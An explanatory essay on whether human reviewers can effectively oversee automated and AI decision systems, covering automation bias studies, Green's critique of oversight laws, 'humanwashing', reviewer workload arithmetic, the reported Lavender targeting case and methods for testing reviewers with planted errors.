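An inspector with that clearance could read every request officials sent to the model, but she would still have to notice the few illegal ones among thousands. Psychologists have known for decades that people are bad at this kind of work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described industrial plants where computers had taken over the controls and an operator stayed on to check that they were working well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", because engineers had automated the plants in the belief that a computer would run them better than the operator could.

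The operator takes over only when something has gone wrong, which is when the job needs the most skill, but by then he is out of practice. He also knows less about the current state of the plant than someone who has been running it. Operators of manual plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. Bainbridge noted that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned the job by hand, and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have those skills. Since a very reliable system gives its operators almost no practice, she thought the most successful systems might require the most spending on operator training.

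Watching is also hard in itself. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. An alarm helps, but someone then has to notice if it stops working.

In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to react, according to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*.

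### How researchers measure automation bias

Someone reviewing loan applications can stay alert more easily than someone watching an empty road, because every case calls for a judgment. The greater danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. In an omission error, people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a doctor leaves a very sick man in the waiting room because the triage software didn't flag him. In a commission error, people follow the machine's advice although the evidence contradicts it, as when a doctor gives a patient a drug that the software recommends but his chart rules out.

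Researchers measure the bias by giving people advice that is deliberately wrong and counting how many follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
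|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the software's advice was wrong. The table doesn't show how they would have done alone, so part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping them. The software's error rate was also unrealistic, since few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. Radiologists might trust a more accurate tool even more.

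The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another experiment, with 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions far more likely and wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. It also finds that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, and that showing them the AI's reasons doesn't reliably help and sometimes makes them trust a wrong answer more.

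### When people improve on the machine

Reviewers also see correct advice, so these experiments don't settle whether having a reviewer is worthwhile overall. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) addressed that question by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI did separately and together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

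On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone, but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended heavily on which was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same design for different tasks:

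| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

For every 100 hotel reviews, the AI alone made 27 mistakes, and people with the AI made 31. When people overrode the AI, they must have introduced about four more errors than they corrected. In the bird task, mistakes fell from 27 to 10 per 100, so people corrected at least 17 of the AI's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

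This is a problem for employers, who often buy software because it does a job better than their staff. They may still have reason to keep a reviewer who lowers average accuracy by four points, because that reviewer might prevent the one error in a thousand that would kill somebody, and that error counts no more than any other in an average. The experiments also predate today's models. Still, they cast doubt on the popular remedy of giving reviewers explanations or statements of the AI's confidence, neither of which made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together.

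### Recruiters and lenders who had been warned

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people would stop an AI from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose whom to hire or lend to in 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or played a game that tested whether they would repay a loan. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well.

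About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" AI that used both, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the AI users which kind they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference, as the professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair AI, and when they used the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians.

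Yet the professionals didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to rely on software, rather than automation bias. The professionals often disagreed with the AI but still let it change whom they discriminated against, so frequent disagreement doesn't show that a reviewer is independent.

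The experiment may make reviewers look worse than they are. The professionals had no information about applicants that the generic AI lacked, so they could add little beyond their own preferences, whereas a real recruiter can call a former employer. But real recruiters also answer to their firms, and in follow-up interviews the professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such data would have shown these professionals a pattern that nobody can see in 12 separate choices.

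### Professionals using language models

Reviewers can also fail by ignoring good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it, so the doctors who did have it evidently got very little out of it.

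Newer trials give doctors the AI's advice while they work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning simulated patients. It found signs that doctors relied too much on the AI, and it argues that the value of such advice may depend on how it fits into a doctor's reasoning as well as on the model's quality. Doctors presumably find it harder to question advice that arrives before they have formed a view.

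The most reassuring trial involved real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether specialists simply adopted the assessments of a chatbot called PreA. If they had, their clinical notes should have differed from those of colleagues without the chatbot. A computer program distinguished the two sets of notes hardly better than chance, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The specialists examined their own patients, which probably helped them form their own judgments. But the trial doesn't show that they would have caught a serious error by the chatbot, because the notes would probably also have been similar if the chatbot was usually right.

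*EduPanel* (2026) had experts check an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They rarely revised their own ratings, even when they recognised that something was wrong with the AI's. An organisation that counts objections might therefore overestimate how many errors its reviewers correct.

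These studies mostly capture people's first encounters with a tool, and reviewers may get less careful as they get used to it. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on the research literature and interviews with 14 experts in security, AI safety and related fields. It concludes that as agents prove useful, operators read their outputs less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give. This conclusion rests on expert opinion rather than measurement, but it is what Bainbridge's account would predict.

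### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

If reviewers miss many errors, a law requiring them could do harm by making people feel safe. Green makes this argument about governments. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms, and found that these documents rarely cite evidence that people can do so.

The evidence he collected is mostly discouraging. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. That disparity is hard to defend as correcting the software's errors, even if it is debatable whether a judge was wrong to detain any particular person. Training reduces automation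 bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules excuse bad systems. An agency can praise its software as more objective than its staff, then answer critics by saying that staff make the final decision. If that decision is wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the person who made it. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and his commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers deserved some of the blame, but they hadn't chosen the system. After Herzberg's death, prosecutors also charged the car's operator but not Uber.

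Green wants an agency to publish its reasons for using an algorithm and evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to get public approval before it starts. He doesn't want governments to remove the reviewer and let the software decide. He also points out that perfect reviewers wouldn't make every system acceptable. For example, catching false matches in facial recognition doesn't answer the objection that the police shouldn't be tracking people at all.

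Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is probably too sweeping. In an evaluation he mentions of software that scores reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff overrode many of the software's errors. The staff could draw on details of the report itself, which may be why they did better than people in experiments who saw only what the software saw. Still, Green is right that an agency should have to show that its reviewers are effective.

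### "Humanwashing" and a reply

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, apply a similar criticism to companies, researchers and commentators. A company can say there is a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe without explaining what the human does, just as it can use vague environmental language to appear green. A proposed EU law on liability for AI, since withdrawn, would have given companies another reason to make this claim, because it did not cover systems in which a person played a role.

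Wilson and colleagues also object to the word "loop". It comes from robotics, where a controller receives information from sensors and sends commands back to the machine, so a person in the loop can steer the robot. In everyday speech, a colleague who keeps you in the loop only keeps you informed. Wilson and colleagues argue that calling a reviewer "in the loop" can therefore make someone who receives information seem to have control. They suggest asking what effect the person has on decisions and what evidence there is for it. If there is no evident effect, the phrase is probably humanwashing.

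That is a good test, but Wilson and colleagues go too far when they infer from Vaccaro's results that better models may lead to worse outcomes. The losses Vaccaro and colleagues found are relative to the AI working alone. With the hotel reviews, people using the AI did worse than the AI alone but far better than people without it. A better model can therefore improve the final decisions even if the reviewer's changes start to do more harm than good.

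The main reply to critics of oversight is that badly designed review doesn't discredit all review. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things people might expect of an overseer, from least to most demanding: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and doing better together with the AI than either would alone. Vaccaro's meta-analysis tests only the last of these. A pharmacist who takes over when the prescribing software crashes has prevented harm, even if she would never outperform the software when it is working.

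The recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no information that the AI lacked, so their failure is weak evidence about recruiters who can interview applicants. But a company that defends its own review process this way still needs to show that its reviewers have information the AI lacks.

### What one reviewer can check

Even a good reviewer will miss most errors if there are too many cases to check. Suppose an insurer's software decides 2,000 claims a day and gets 2% of them wrong, which makes 40 errors. A reviewer who spends five minutes carefully checking each claim can get through 96 in an eight-hour day without a break. If she picks them at random, they will include about 1.9 errors. If she catches 80% of the errors in the claims she checks, she will find about 1.5 a day, leaving about 38 uncorrected.

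She can do much better if another program scores each claim for risk. Suppose the riskiest 5%, or 100 claims, contain half the errors. If she spends her day on those, she will see about 19 errors and catch about 15. The insurer would need 21 people to review every claim, and they would catch 32 errors and miss 8.

Now suppose the volume grows tenfold, and the share of errors stays the same.

| Arrangement | 2,000 claims a day, 40 wrong | 20,000 claims a day, 400 wrong |
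|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, random claims | Catches 1.5 | Catches 1.5 |
| One reviewer, riskiest claims | Catches 15 | Catches 15 |
| Enough reviewers for the riskiest 5% | 2 people catch 16 | 11 people catch 160 |
| Enough reviewers for every claim | 21 people catch 32 | 209 people catch 320 |

The single reviewer works as hard as before and catches as many errors, but the share of all errors she catches falls from 38% to 4%. The insurer can still truthfully say that a person reviews its riskiest claims. To keep the same protection, it has to hire reviewers in proportion to the number of claims, which uses up some of the money the software was meant to save. The risk score could also miss a new kind of error, and then the reviewer would never see any examples.

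False alarms can also create more errors than reviewers correct. Suppose reviewers wrongly object to 10% of correct decisions, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, and the insurer reverses every decision they object to. Reviewing all 2,000 claims would then correct 32 errors but make 196 correct decisions wrong, leaving the insurer with 204 wrong decisions instead of 40. Among the riskiest 100 claims, where one in five decisions is wrong, review would correct 16 errors and introduce 8, a modest improvement. A second check before reversing a decision is therefore more important when errors are rarer.

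### Twenty seconds for a target

An insurer might instead tell its one reviewer to approve all 2,000 claims, which would give her 14 seconds for each. Israeli intelligence officers have described working at nearly that speed when choosing people to bomb in Gaza.

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published *'Lavender'*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. Six officers told him that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to identify suspected militants, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. They said that they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was male, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

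The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was a militant. It described its information systems as tools that help analysts, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

Outsiders can't easily check either account. The officers spoke anonymously, and the army has an interest in denying what they said. Both accounts may also be true, since the army could have required an independent examination that officers didn't carry out. If the officers are right, their review could have caught a woman wrongly marked as a target, but hardly any other mistake. At that error rate, an officer who approved 50 targets a day would approve about five people by mistake.

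### When review adds safety, and how to test it

The studies suggest that reviewers are most useful when they know something the software doesn't. The birdwatchers were better than the AI at recognising birds, and the child welfare staff had the details of each report. Reviewers are also more useful when errors aren't too rare in their queue. They still need the time and effective means that the checklist for real control requires.

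Changing how reviewers work may also help. Green cites evidence that people make better use of an algorithm if they record their own judgment before seeing its advice. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Both take time, so an organisation that adopts them has to give its reviewers fewer cases.

An organisation can find out how well its reviewers do by planting errors. Airports already do this. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage, and tells screeners afterwards whether they spotted them. The insurer could do the same with claims:

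1. Take old claims whose correct outcome is known, and change the software's decision on some of them to a wrong one. Include subtle errors as well as obvious ones.
2. Mix them into the reviewers' normal queue over several weeks, with enough correct decisions to measure false alarms.
3. Count how many planted errors the reviewers object to, how many correct decisions they object to, and how many of their objections actually change the outcome.
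4. Remove every planted case before it affects a customer.

Ten planted errors are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch eight of them, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 94%. If they catch 40 out of 50, the range narrows to between 67% and 89%. The insurer should also look at the results by hour of the day and by workload, because reviewers may catch 80% of errors on a quiet morning but only 30% on a busy afternoon.

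Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. The insurer can reduce that risk by telling reviewers that the queue contains planted errors and by keeping those errors rare. Planting too many would also inflate the share that reviewers catch, since people look more carefully when they expect to find something. The test covers only the errors that someone thought to plant. To learn whether the reviewers improve decisions overall, the insurer could have the software alone, the reviewers alone, and both together decide the same sample of old claims.

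Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, argues that nobody should rely on human oversight that fails such tests. If the insurer's reviewers catch only 20% of planted errors, the insurer could give them more time, better information or fewer cases, and test them again. If that doesn't help, it should assume its software is effectively unsupervised and decide whether to use it anyway.
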